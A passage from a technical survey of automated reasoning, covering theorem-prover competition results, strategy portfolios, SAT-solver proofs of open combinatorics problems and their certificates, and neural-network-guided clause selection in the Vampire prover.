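|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 33 (77%) | 422 (92%) |
| Vampire 4.9 | 30 (70%) | 436 (95%) |
| E 3.3.0 | 16 (37%) | 348 (76%) |
| Prover9 | 8 (19%) | 111 (24%) |

All four did worse on the new problems. Prover9's settings date from 2009, so nobody tuned them on more recent additions to the library, and its lower score suggests that the new problems were somewhat harder. Vampire's score didn't fall much more than Prover9's in relative terms, which is weak evidence that Vampire wasn't overtuned to the older problems. E's score fell much more, but almost entirely because it solved only one of the 18 new problems with equality. The solver cvc5 solved 16 of those 18 but none of the 25 new problems without equality. Because the results are so lopsided, a few groups of related problems probably decided most of these scores.

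### Where the gains came from

Vampire still runs the given-clause loop, with superposition at its core. Many of the changes since Otter make the loop run faster or avoid more useless clauses.

Some of the speed comes from term indexing. For each new clause, the prover has to find every stored clause that could combine with it or simplify it. There may be millions of stored clauses, too many to check one by one. An index stores terms in a tree where those that begin alike share a branch, as a dictionary groups words by their first letters, so the prover can dismiss thousands of candidates with one comparison. *The VAMPIRE Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of index in Vampire. The prover uses code trees for rewriting with equations and removing duplicates, and substitution trees for other inferences.

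A second improvement, AVATAR, deals with long clauses. Resolving a clause with five alternatives against one with four leaves a clause with up to seven, so long clauses tend to produce longer ones. Suppose the prover has derived

x + y = y + x, or z·z = z.

The two parts have no variable in common. The clause therefore means that either addition is always commutative or every element equals its own square. Vampire handles this as follows:

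1. It gives each part a name, say P and Q, and passes "P or Q" to a SAT solver.
2. The SAT solver picks a combination that satisfies everything it has received, for example P true.
3. Vampire adds x + y = y + x to its clauses, marked as depending on P, and continues the search with this short equation in place of the long clause.
4. If it derives a contradiction that depends on P, it passes "not P" to the SAT solver, which then has to choose Q.
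5. When no combination is left, the original clauses are contradictory and the proof is complete.

The SAT solver does the case analysis, which it is much better suited to, and the first-order prover works with short clauses. The SAT solver's choices also follow written rules, so AVATAR doesn't make the search less readable.

For problems with thousands of axioms, Vampire can use SInE, a hand-written filter that won the division for large theories in 2008 and that other teams adopted. Vampire also has a mode that looks for small counterexamples by translating the problem for a SAT solver, which helps explain its success with false conjectures.

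More cores also helped, but they can't explain most of Vampire's lead over Prover9, which uses only one. Vampire used an average of 41 seconds of processor time, summed over all cores, on each first-order problem it solved in 2025. At that average, at most 156 of the 455 solved problems can have taken 120 seconds or more. A single core switching between the same strategies could therefore have solved at least 299 problems in two minutes each, two and a half times Prover9's total.

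CASC results can't separate the effects of calculus, data structures and strategies, because developers change all three at once. But the developers consider strategies very important. Bártek and colleagues advise users against running Vampire with a single strategy, since it probably won't suit the problem.

### How to build a portfolio

Vampire has more than 200 options, including the age-weight ratio, the term ordering and whether to use AVATAR. According to Bártek and colleagues, the prover behaves so chaotically that even experts often misjudge which options will suit a problem.

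Sutcliffe plotted how long several provers took on the problems they solved, and found that each reaches a point after which more time yields very few further solutions. He called it the Peter Principle Point, after the idea that people rise to their level of incompetence. A strategy that succeeds usually does so early, so a prover with a portfolio of strategies loses little by stopping one and trying another. With eight cores and 120 seconds, a prover has 960 core-seconds, enough to try 96 strategies for ten seconds each.

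To choose the strategies, developers run a large number of them on known problems and record which ones each strategy solves. They then usually apply some form of greedy cover. The first pick is the strategy that solves the most problems, and each later pick is the one that adds the most problems not yet covered. Here is a small invented example with four strategies and ten problems:

| Strategy | Problems it solves | Total | New after picking A | New after picking A and D |
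|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | – | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5, 8, 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 7, 8, 10 | 3 | 3 | – |

The procedure picks A, then D, then C, which together cover all ten problems. It skips B, the second-best strategy on its own, because B solves nearly the same problems as A, and it picks the two weakest strategies, D and C, instead. Greedy cover doesn't always find the best schedule, but its first k picks always cover at least 63% as many of the known problems as the best possible k strategies.

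Schulz built E's 2025 schedules in this way, separately for each class of problem and one time slice at a time. He tested about 650 strategies on all TPTP problems and about 7,000 more on equational problems. About 450 of these strategies appear in at least one schedule.

Since 2010, Vampire's developers have used a tool called Spider, which tries random strategies on training problems and then builds a schedule from those that solve problems quickly and complement each other. The schedule may fit the training problems too closely, and the team has recently worked on making schedules work better on new problems.

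### Whether a tuned schedule is still readable

A prover that runs a schedule of hundreds of machine-chosen strategies still meets the definition of a transparent reasoner, because anyone can look up which strategy was running and what rule it used to pick a clause. But the schedule contains no mathematical reason for the choice of strategies. Strategy 212 may be included because it once solved nine problems that the first 211 missed, and probably nobody knows why it solved them. The strategies run separately, so a developer can delete one and lose only the problems that no other strategy solves in the time available. Developers have no comparable way to predict the effect of removing one weight from a neural network.

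People can also still design a portfolio by hand. Zipperposition's developers put theirs together by inspecting TPTP problems, and the prover's choice of strategies depends only on whether a problem is first-order or higher-order. In 2025 it solved 415 of the 500 higher-order problems, more than E's 395, although some of its strategies call E to finish a proof. In first-order logic it solved 267 problems to E's 364. These scores reflect the whole provers and not just their schedules, but they show that a prover can be strong without a machine-tuned schedule.

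### Twee, a prover with hardly any tuning

Twee is an even better example of how far a simple search can go. Nick Smallbone of Chalmers University of Technology wrote it to handle only equations, using an approach based on Knuth and Bendix's completion method. It uses the same strategy for every problem. In 2025 it solved 258 of the 300 problems in the unit equality division, five fewer than Vampire, including seven that no other system solved.

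Twee generates candidate equations from conflicts between its rewrite rules. It scores each one by a weighted sum of the sizes of its two sides and works on the candidate with the lowest score. When measuring size, it counts a repeated part of a term only once. For instance, (x·y)·(x·y) has seven symbols, but Twee counts only four because it skips the second x·y. Twee therefore favours equations with a repetitive structure, which an ordinary count would push to the back of the queue.

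Much of Twee's strength comes from discarding redundant inferences, which equations such as x·y = y·x produce in enormous numbers. Twee discards a candidate equation if the existing rules already prove it for every possible ordering of its variables. It stores each waiting candidate in 12 bytes, just enough to reconstruct it when needed, so it can run for an hour or more without filling memory.

At CASC, Twee runs as several parallel copies with different parameters, only some of which use a transformation that directs the search towards the goal. These are a handful of fixed variants, and nothing in Smallbone's description suggests a large automated search for them. E solved 222 problems, 36 fewer than Twee, although Schulz had tried thousands of strategies for it on equational problems. In this branch of mathematics, better ways of discarding equations evidently mattered more than a bigger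 portfolio of strategies.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee success. Toma, another equational prover, makes just two runs per problem and solved 114. Vampire's developers adapted Twee's goal-directed transformation for their own prover and call it highly effective, so tuning alone doesn't explain Vampire's narrow lead. Twee's success is also limited to equations, and it can't read most of the problems in the first-order division.

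### A learned entrant under the same limits

CASC-30 also had an entrant with learned clause selection, CSI_Enigma, which ran in the demonstration division on the same problems and under the same time limit as the competing systems. It solved 402 of the 500 first-order problems, 38 more than E and 53 fewer than Vampire 5.0. The results list no acceptable proofs for any demonstration system on these problems, so a fair comparison counts every problem the others solved, with or without an acceptable proof.

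The system has two parts, CSI and ENIGMA. CSI is a prover that works on several clauses at once and is good at deriving short facts, and its developers describe no learning in it. ENIGMA guides clause selection with a model trained on earlier proofs. The developers don't specify the kind of model, which could have been a set of decision trees or a neural network, since ENIGMA has used both.

The score therefore doesn't isolate the effect of learning, but the learned part probably accounts for most of the 38 extra problems solved in 2025. In 2024, CSI_E, which apparently combined CSI with the ordinary E, solved 366 first-order problems, while E alone solved 370. This suggests that CSI added little that year, although the versions and the problems had changed by 2025. ENIGMA had also come second in CASC's first-order division in 2020, ahead of E and behind Vampire, according to DHBW Stuttgart's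 page on E.

CSI_Enigma also did fairly well on the 43 new problems, solving 30, as many as Vampire 4.9 and nearly twice as many as E. So its advantage over E is unlikely to come only from training on problems already in the library. It still finished well behind a prover whose developers had spent decades on its data structures, calculus and schedules but had not yet added a neural network.

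## SAT solvers and proofs by enormous case analysis, 2014 to 2026

Vampire uses a SAT solver only for its case analysis, but since 2014 researchers have used SAT solvers on their own to answer combinatorics questions that had been open for decades. The solvers search by readable rules, so these answers are among the clearest successes of transparent reasoning on open problems. However, people did much of the preparation, and the proofs are often far too large to read.

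### Turning a question into a formula

The mathematician Issai Schur studied colourings of the whole numbers. Suppose someone colours 1, 2, 3 and so on red or blue, and no sum a + b = c may have all three numbers in the same colour (a and b may be equal). The numbers 1 to 4 are possible, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. To find out whether 1 to 5 are possible too, take one variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each sum then gives two clauses. For 2 + 3 = 5 they are:

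- 2 is not red, or 3 is not red, or 5 is not red.
- 2 is red, or 3 is red, or 5 is red.

The other sums are 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4, so there are twelve clauses. A colouring exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all twelve.

A formula with five variables has only 32 assignments, which a person could check by hand. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) asked whether the numbers 1 to 161 can be coloured with five colours so that no solution of a + b = c has all its numbers in the same colour. The formula for this problem has 805 variables, and proving that no such colouring exists means ruling out 5^161 colourings.

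### Clause learning

Most SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which dates from the late 1990s. On the small problem above, a run could go like this:

1. **Decide.** The solver sets 3 to red. Nothing follows yet, so it also sets 5 to red.
2. **Propagate.** Since 2 + 3 = 5, 2 has to be blue. Since 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, both 1 and 4 then have to be red.
3. **Find a conflict.** Now 1, 3 and 4 are all red, although 1 + 3 = 4.
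4. **Learn a clause.** The solver traces the conflict back. The numbers 1 and 4 were red only because 2 was blue, so red for 3 and blue for 2 can never go together, whatever the colour of 5. The solver adds the clause "3 is not red, or 2 is red".
5. **Jump back.** It undoes the decision about 5 and keeps the one about 3. The new clause makes 2 red, so 1 and 4 are blue. Then 5 has to be red because of 1 + 4 = 5, and blue because of 2 + 3 = 5.

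This second conflict depends only on the decision about 3, so the solver learns "3 is not red". With 3 blue, the same argument with the colours swapped gives "2 is not red" and then a contradiction that doesn't depend on any decision, so no valid colouring of 1 to 5 exists.

The solver derives each learned clause from the formula by resolution. In step 4, for example, it combines "1, 3 and 4 are not all red" with "2 or 4 is red" and "1 or 2 is red". This "learning" is unrelated to machine learning. The solver fits nothing to data from other problems, and it normally discards its learned clauses when the run ends.

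The solver still has to choose which variable to set next. A common rule gives each variable a score, raises it whenever the variable takes part in a conflict, and otherwise lets the score decay over time. A person can read this rule and work out every choice the solver makes with it, though this would be too tedious after a million conflicts.

### Symmetry and splitting

The two halves of the small example differ only in the names of the colours. Symmetry breaking removes such repetition. If a colouring existed, swapping red and blue would give another, so adding "3 is red" to the formula lets the solver skip the second half. With five colours there are 120 ways to rename them, and a solver without symmetry breaking may have to refute the same case 120 times. Some newer tools handle symmetry during the search instead. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes a framework in which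 a separate component checks the partly built graph and makes the solver abandon it if it isn't the chosen representative of its class of equivalent graphs.

Hard problems also need to be split into cases. In cube-and-conquer, one program does this by fixing a few variables in every consistent way. Each combination of fixed values is called a cube. A clause-learning solver then refutes each cube, and because the cubes are independent, thousands of processors can share the work.

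Programs usually choose a splitting variable by looking ahead. The program sets each candidate variable to true, propagates, and measures how much the formula has changed, usually with a weighted count of the newly shortened clauses. It does the same for false and multiplies the two results, because a good split makes both cases much easier than the original. It then splits on the variable with the largest product.

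Splitting can save time even on a single core. On one piece of the Schur problem, Heule found that a moderate number of cubes increased the total time, because some cubes were about as hard as the whole piece, but that total time was shortest with around 10,000 cubes. The rule for choosing splits therefore matters a great deal, and in most of the results below people designed or tuned it by hand.

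### Certificates

A colouring is easy to check, but a solver's report that none exists could be due to a bug. Solvers therefore write a certificate, which is essentially the list of clauses they learned. For the small example it has four lines:

1. 3 is not red, or 2 is red.
2. 3 is not red.
3. 2 is not red.
4. The empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

A program can check a line without search by assuming the opposite and propagating the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For line 1, it assumes that 3 is red and 2 is blue, and finds that 1 and 4 must be red. This is a contradiction because 1 + 3 = 4 and all three numbers are red.

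Symmetry breaking can add clauses that don't follow from the formula. The clause "3 is red" doesn't follow, since a colouring with 3 blue might exist, but adding it can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. DRAT, which became the standard format, allows such steps if they pass a mechanical test, and also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs. Its successor, LRAT, numbers the clauses and lists which earlier ones to use at each step. This makes the certificate longer, but it makes the checker faster and simple enough that several groups have proved their checkers correct in a proof assistant.

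The certificates are also hard to store. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that checks a certificate while the solver is still generating it, then produces a Lean theorem. Szeider used it to import 174 terabytes of certificates for the empty hexagon problem without saving any of them to disk. The theorem's correctness depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because the kernel accepts the compiled checker's result without repeating the check. A faulty or malicious certificate can only make the check fail.

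### Five open problems

The main results since 2014 vary enormously in size:

| Problem | Year | Solving time | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős discrepancy, C = 2 | 2014 | 6 hours | 13 GB |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 2016 | 35,000 CPU hours | almost 200 TB |
| Schur number five | 2017 | 123,000 CPU hours | over 2,000 TB, compressed |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension 7 | 2019 | 82 CPU hours | 224 GB |
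| Empty hexagon number | 2024 | 17,300 CPU hours | 180 TB |

(The certificates are in different formats, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. The Keller row gives the largest of three computations.)

**Erdős discrepancy.** Take an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, and add up every d-th term, starting with the d-th. Paul Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that for any bound C, some such running sum eventually goes above C or below −C. Konev and Lisitsa settled the case C = 2 in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014). They found a sequence of 1,160 terms that stays within the bound and proved that no sequence of 1,161 terms does. An earlier special-purpose program had reached only 1,124 terms. Konev and Lisitsa used standard solvers, and their own contribution was mainly the translation of the problem into SAT, which tracks each running sum with a small automaton and stores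 its state in three bits. For C = 3 they found a sequence of 13,000 terms but did not find an upper limit on the length.

Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. They split the problem into a million subproblems (cubes) and finished in about two days on 800 cores. They estimated that the computation would have taken 300,000 CPU hours with the standard splitting rule. Heule cut this to 35,000 by tuning the constants in the rule by hand. Graham paid the prize, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

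Heule proved that Schur number five is 160. This is the largest n for which the integers from 1 to n can be given five colours without any solution to a + b = c in a single colour. Early experiments with a standard rule for splitting the problem suggested that the proof would take many decades of CPU time. He found that the rule gave too much weight to the clauses that forbid a single-colour sum, which vastly outnumber the clauses that require each number to have a colour. He changed the weighting and found a way to predict which subproblems, called cubes, would be hard. These changes cut the time to 14 CPU years, spread over 10.3 million cubes. Producing and checking the final certificate took another 36 CPU years.

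**Keller's conjecture.** In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if equal cubes fill a space of n dimensions, two of them must share a complete face. Mathematicians had proved this up to dimension 6 and refuted it from dimension 8 on. For dimension 7, a series of papers had reduced the question to whether a graph with 279,936 vertices contains 128 that are all connected to one another. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, proved that it doesn't. General-purpose symmetry breaking would have needed a few CPU years for this graph. They fixed most of the coordinates of three vertices with a pencil-and-paper argument, had the computer sort the remaining cases into symmetry classes, and needed 43 hours. (They also solved two larger graphs, so that the result would depend on fewer of the earlier papers.)

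**The empty hexagon number.** Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. A known set of 29 points has no such hexagon, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one. Their formula uses a variable for each three points to record which side of the line through the first two the third lies on, and contains no coordinates.

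They estimated that a direct translation with standard splitting would take about 1,000 CPU years, but their final version took two. One gain came from checking that just one triangle inside a hexagon is empty, which is enough to find an empty hexagon, instead of checking all twenty. The idea came from seeing the solver remove some of the other triangles itself. They also chose the splitting variables by hand. On an easier test problem, their split needed 231 CPU hours, compared with roughly 1,000 without any split and 10,000 with the automatic tool that had worked for Schur number five.

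In four of the five cases, someone who understood the problem made the search take many times less computation, much as McCune did for the Robbins problem. The resulting rules are readable, but a person had to find them.

### Checking the translation

A certificate proves only that a formula has no solution, not that the formula correctly encodes the mathematical problem. For the Pythagorean triples problem, 19 lines of code generate the formula, and a careful reader can check them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) confirmed the million cases with a formally verified checker in 2,608 CPU days, but assumed that the problem had been translated correctly into the formula.

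The hexagon translation is much harder to check by eye. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues write in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) that the original argument for the translation was only sketched and had several gaps. They filled the gaps and proved in Lean that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would satisfy the formula. The theorem stood, but the translation was the part of the work where the certificates could not have caught a human mistake.

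### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later projects have used the same methods on a wider range of questions, often with far less computing. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that no five voters' rankings can produce certain patterns of who beats whom in pairwise votes. Each of its four certified computations took between 25 and 1,293 core-hours. The project checked each certificate, published a short fingerprint of it and deleted the certificate itself, so anyone who wants to recheck a certificate has to run the solver again. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) gives checked proofs for the Ramsey numbers R(3,8) and R(3,9), with the help of a computer algebra system.

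Splitting and certificates also work without a SAT solver. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) used integer programming, which works with inequalities over whole numbers, to prove Chvátal's conjecture about families of sets when the sets are drawn from eight elements. It split the problem into 38 parts, solved them and produced certificates in under twelve hours of computing time, and checked the certificates in 33 minutes. Without the split, the certificate would have been over a terabyte, too big for the checker.

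The exact value of the fifth weak Schur number, for which a and b must differ, is still unproven, although Heule named it in 2017 as a more realistic target than Schur number six. People had conjectured since the 1950s that it was 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a colouring by Fred Rowley that shows it is more than 200.

### Who wins the SAT competition

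The yearly SAT competition tests solvers on a few hundred problems, many from hardware and software verification. In the main track, each solver runs on one core for up to 5,000 seconds per problem. If it reports that a formula has no solution, the answer counts only if it also supplies a certificate that a verified checker accepts in time.

The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that Kissat, a solver by Armin Biere and colleagues, won all three gold medals in the 2024 main track. The runners-up were descendants of earlier versions of Kissat. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists a Kissat variant, AE-Kissat-MAB, as the next winner. It solved 327 of 400 problems, while Kissat solved 321. "MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, a simple statistical method that earlier variants used to switch between two readable rules based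 on how well each was doing in the current run.

In 2026 the winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds and breaks symmetries automatically. It solved 276 problems, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a page by SAtRes, a research group that also competed. The group's system, Mallob, won the parallel track. It solved 300 problems with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. A version of Mallob that checked its proofs as it ran did significantly worse.

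Kissat ranks variables with counters and fixed formulas rather than a neural network, so readable search is the method others try to beat in this competition.

### What neural networks have added

Researchers have tried for years to improve on such rules with neural networks. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2019) introduced NeuroSAT, which Daniel Selsam and colleagues trained to predict whether small random formulas have a solution. It was right about 85% of the time on formulas with 40 variables, which any ordinary solver solves instantly and without errors.

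Its successor NeuroCore left the solving to an ordinary solver, but periodically replaced the solver's scores with a network's estimate of which variables matter for a contradiction. In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019), Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner report that this helped the older solvers MiniSat and Glucose solve 10% and 11% more problems from the 2018 competition. NeuroBack, by Wenxi Wang and colleagues (2024), runs its network only once, before the search begins, to predict which value the solver should try first for each variable. In its developers' tests, NeuroBack helped Kissat solve up to 5.2% more problems from the 2022 competition and 7.4% more from 2023.

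A gain of that size would be valuable, since the 2025 winner solved only 2% more problems than Kissat. But it's small beside what people have achieved by studying one problem closely. Hand tuning made the Pythagorean triples search over eight times faster, and the hexagon search about 500 times. (The comparison is loose, because a solver that becomes several times faster may solve only a few per cent more problems within a time limit.)

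NeuroCore and NeuroBack rarely call their networks because SAT solvers work so fast. On one piece of the hexagon problem, Heule and Scheucher recorded 343 million propagations and 235,000 conflicts in 39 seconds, or about a tenth of a microsecond per propagation and 170 microseconds per conflict. A solver usually makes several decisions between conflicts. If it called a network only once per conflict, and each call took one millisecond, the time per conflict would rise about sevenfold. The network would then have to avoid about six in seven conflicts to break even.

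Compute-intensive guidance seems better suited to choosing splits, since one bad split can add hours to the search. The Ramsey project tried AlphaMapleSAT, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to explore the effects of several successive splits before choosing one. Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the solver's rules as ordinary code, which requires no extra computation during the search and leaves the rules readable.

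### What the method can't do

A SAT solver needs a finite question, so someone must first reduce the problem to one. For Keller's conjecture this took three decades, from a first reduction in 1986 to the final one in 2017. For the Pythagorean triples problem the reduction was easy, but only because the answer was no. If all the positive integers could be divided as the problem requires, the solver would have found a division up to any limit it was given, and the question would still be open. The general Erdős discrepancy conjecture covers every bound C, so no single run could have settled it. Terence Tao proved it by hand the year after Konev and Lisitsa's result. Finite computations can sometimes support a general argument. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) uses SAT solving to improve bounds for Norin's conjecture, which concerns edge colourings of cubes in any dimension.

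A finite problem may still be too large for a SAT solver. Heule and Scheucher confirmed in under nine seconds that 17 points always contain a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside. The first proof, in 2006, took 1,500 CPU hours. The next case is whether 33 points always contain a convex seven-sided polygon, and *Notes on the 33-point Erdős–Szekeres problem* (2025) ruled out only some families of arrangements. *Approaching the Conway-99 problem using SAT solvers* (2026) found that using solvers as black boxes was not enough to settle a famous question about a graph with 99 vertices.

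The proofs also tend to explain very little. Heule and colleagues call such a proof, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They could still partly explain why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid division up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 fits in neither part. But the reason those four numbers must be placed that way is hard to find in the case analysis. Konev and Lisitsa looked for a simpler core in their own proof and found only that some of the sums weren't needed.

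When a SAT solver finds an example instead of ruling one out, people can study it. In fair division, an allocation is EFX if nobody would prefer another person's share after any single item is removed from it. Whether an EFX allocation always exists was a well-known open question until a SAT solver unexpectedly found a counterexample, as *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) reports. The researchers then used a second solver to look for patterns in the counterexample, and used those patterns to write an explanation that people can follow.

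## Neural networks inside first-order provers, 2017 to 2026

A SAT solver makes decisions too quickly to run a neural network for each one. First-order provers such as Vampire do much more work per decision, because they combine every clause they pick with all the clauses they picked before, so a better choice can save more time than the network takes to run. A network can also take over clause selection while the rest of the prover stays the same, which makes its contribution easier to measure.

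### From ENIGMA to Vampire

Learning can help a prover before its search starts, by choosing which facts from a large library to give it. Researchers have exported the theorems in the Mizar proof assistant's library in two versions, which show how much this choice matters. A "bushy" problem contains only the facts that the human proof needed, while a "chainy" one contains everything that came before the theorem. Chvalovský and colleagues cite a large evaluation from 2023 in which ENIGMA and related learned methods proved about 75% of the bushy problems but only about 60% of the chainy ones. The surplus facts therefore reduced the number of theorems proved by about a fifth.

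Jan Jakubův and Josef Urban introduced ENIGMA in 2017 to guide clause selection in the prover E with a model trained on earlier proofs. It works best in combination with E's ordinary selection rules, which are good, readable heuristics, so it improves on them without fully replacing them. At CASC in 2020 it solved 50 more problems than E, though Suda notes that the details of this success remain unpublished.

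Most of the published gains were on problems from the Mizar library, which share one origin and one format. In *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer*, Suda (2021) considerably improved Vampire's performance on that library with a neural network that was fast because it used only a clause's derivation and ignored its content. TPTP was a harder test because its problems come from many fields and were written in many styles over several decades.

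### How the network scores a clause

Suda's 2025 design for Vampire generalises the two numbers that provers have used since Otter, a clause's age and its weight. Age is roughly the depth of the derivation, the tree of inferences that led to the clause. Weight is the number of symbols, which is the size of the tree that the clause's own formula forms. The new network describes each of these trees with 32 numbers instead of one, and training determines how it calculates them. It works as follows:

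1. Before the search, a graph neural network reads the whole problem as a graph, with nodes for clauses, terms, variables and symbols. Each node starts with a few simple features, such as how many arguments a symbol takes.
2. In each of eight rounds, every node updates its list of numbers, or vector, from those of its neighbours. For one kind of link the rule is: new x = ReLU(W₁x + W₂ · average of the neighbours' x). W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
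3. During the search, a recursive network computes a vector for each new clause from its derivation. It combines a vector for the inference rule with the vectors of the parent clauses. This is the generalised age.
4. Another recursive network works through the formula, from the symbols to the terms to the whole clause. This is the generalised weight.
5. A small final network joins the two vectors a and w with a list s of 12 simple features, including the ordinary age and weight, and computes the score:

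h = ReLU(W₃ · [w, a, s] + b)

score = v · h

Here b and v are lists of learned weights, and h has 256 entries.

The graph network is slow, so it runs only once. Vampire also collects new clauses and scores them in batches just before it has to pick one. Simplification deletes many clauses before Vampire would score them.

The network's input does not include the names of symbols, so renaming "+" to "·" changes nothing. The network also treats all variables in a formula alike, so x·(x·y) = y and x·(y·x) = y receive the same generalised weight, and it can distinguish them only by their derivations and ages.

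Vampire keeps the waiting clauses in a single queue and always picks the one with the highest score. A clause's score never changes during the run. The inference rules stay the same, so the proofs are as checkable as before. But Vampire is no longer guaranteed to pick every clause eventually, as it was when the old rule regularly picked the oldest one.

### Learning from finished proofs

To train the network, Suda treats the scores as odds. If clause C has score l(C), the softmax formula gives it the probability

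π(C) = e^l(C) / Σ e^l(D),

where the sum runs over all waiting clauses D. A clause whose score is higher by 1 is then about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. A standard method of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) changes the network's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · r(C) · ∇ log π(C).

The reward r(C) is 1 if the picked clause C ended up in the proof and 0 otherwise, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of weight change that raises log π(C) fastest.

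With a reward of 0, the rule would make no update when the prover picked a useless clause. At every selection in a successful run, Suda's version therefore averages ∇ log π over all the waiting clauses that ended up in the proof, regardless of which clause the prover picked. It then averages over the selections in a run and over the problems, so that long runs don't count for more than short ones.

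The earlier proof that a group is commutative if x·x = e for every x provides a small example. At one point in the search, three equations are waiting, and two of them end up in the proof. Suppose that an untrained network gives them the scores 0, 1 and 2:

| Waiting equation | In the proof | Score | Probability | Change | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·(y·(x·y)) = e | yes | 0 | 9% | +0.41 | 0.41 | 17% |
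| x·e = x | yes | 1 | 24% | +0.26 | 1.26 | 40% |
| x·(y·(x·(y·z))) = z | no | 2 | 67% | −0.67 | 1.33 | 43% |

The table applies the change directly to the scores with a step size of 1. With two useful equations, the change for each is ½ minus its probability, and for the useless one it is 0 minus its probability. The chance of picking a useful equation rises from 33% to 57%. After another step x·e = x has the highest score, and after a third both useful equations are ahead of the useless one. (Counting letters would have put all three in the right order from the start.)

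Each training step slightly changes weights that the network uses to score every clause in every problem, so what it learns from one proof can affect its choices in another.

Vampire found the first proofs with its ordinary rule, which alternates between selecting clauses by age and by weight. The network learned from those runs and helped Vampire solve more problems, and Suda used the new proofs to train the next version. Suda also tried starting from a random network. This too ended up ahead of the ordinary rule, because many TPTP problems are so easy that almost random selection solves them, but its final result was lower than when training started from the ordinary rule's proofs.

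### What the network added in 2025

Suda split TPTP's 19,477 first-order problems at random, trained on 15,000 and tested on the rest, with about ten seconds per attempt. After 24 rounds, Vampire with the network solved 54.5% of the unseen problems, 17.8% more than the default strategy. Collecting proofs from several slightly randomised runs per problem and giving more weight to problems that earlier versions had missed raised the gain to 20%. This is larger than the gain from AVATAR, a technique for splitting long clauses that was considered a major advance when Vampire's developers introduced it.

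The network made much better choices but slowed Vampire considerably. On unseen problems that both versions solved, Vampire needed on average 5.5 times fewer picks with the network than without it, and it needed more picks on only 7.2% of them. Of the 30 billion processor instructions allowed per attempt, the network used almost 12 billion, mostly to score clauses during the search.

No single part of the network accounts for the gain. Removing any one of the generalised age, the generalised weight and the simple features made the results only slightly worse, and a network with just one of the three barely improved on the default.

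Suda also trained a network on the whole library, with about 39 seconds per attempt. Over 30 rounds it solved 130 problems with a difficulty rating of 1, meaning no prover had solved them when TPTP last calculated the ratings. According to the library's records, nobody had ever solved 49 of them. The default strategy solved two problems with this rating. The comparison favours the network, because it had 30 rounds of attempts with changing weights and the default had five runs. But the network can't simply have memorised proofs from the default runs that started its training, because those runs solved none of the 130.

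A well-chosen portfolio of readable strategies still solved more problems than a single strategy guided by a neural network. Vampire's competition schedule solved 68% of the problems using seven cores for two minutes, about 80 times the processor time the network-guided strategy had.

### Gains on problems from proof assistants

Chvalovský and colleagues extended the experiment in 2026 to problems that proof assistants produce. They trained a separate network for each source, always starting from Vampire's default strategy, and allowed about twelve seconds per attempt. On 5,000 unseen problems from each source, the results were:

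| Source | Solved without network | Solved with network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| CoqHammer (Rocq) | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The network solved an additional 31% of the Mizar problems, but only 11% of the Isabelle problems and 7% of the Rocq problems. The relative improvement on Rocq was nearly as large as on Mizar, but most of the Rocq problems remained unsolved with or without the network.

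The Isabelle network probably overfitted its training problems. Its results on unseen problems hardly changed after the fifth of 25 rounds and peaked at the tenth. It had trained on 15,000 of the 276,363 available problems, so more data might help. The Mizar network kept improving on unseen problems throughout training.

### Moving a network to unfamiliar problems

On problems from sources they had not trained on, the networks usually did worse than the prover with no network, and their results declined further the longer they trained on their own source. The network trained on TPTP beat the default strategy on Mizar problems, but TPTP includes 1,840 problems from Mizar. When Chvalovský and colleagues removed these and trained a new network, its results also soon fell below the default.

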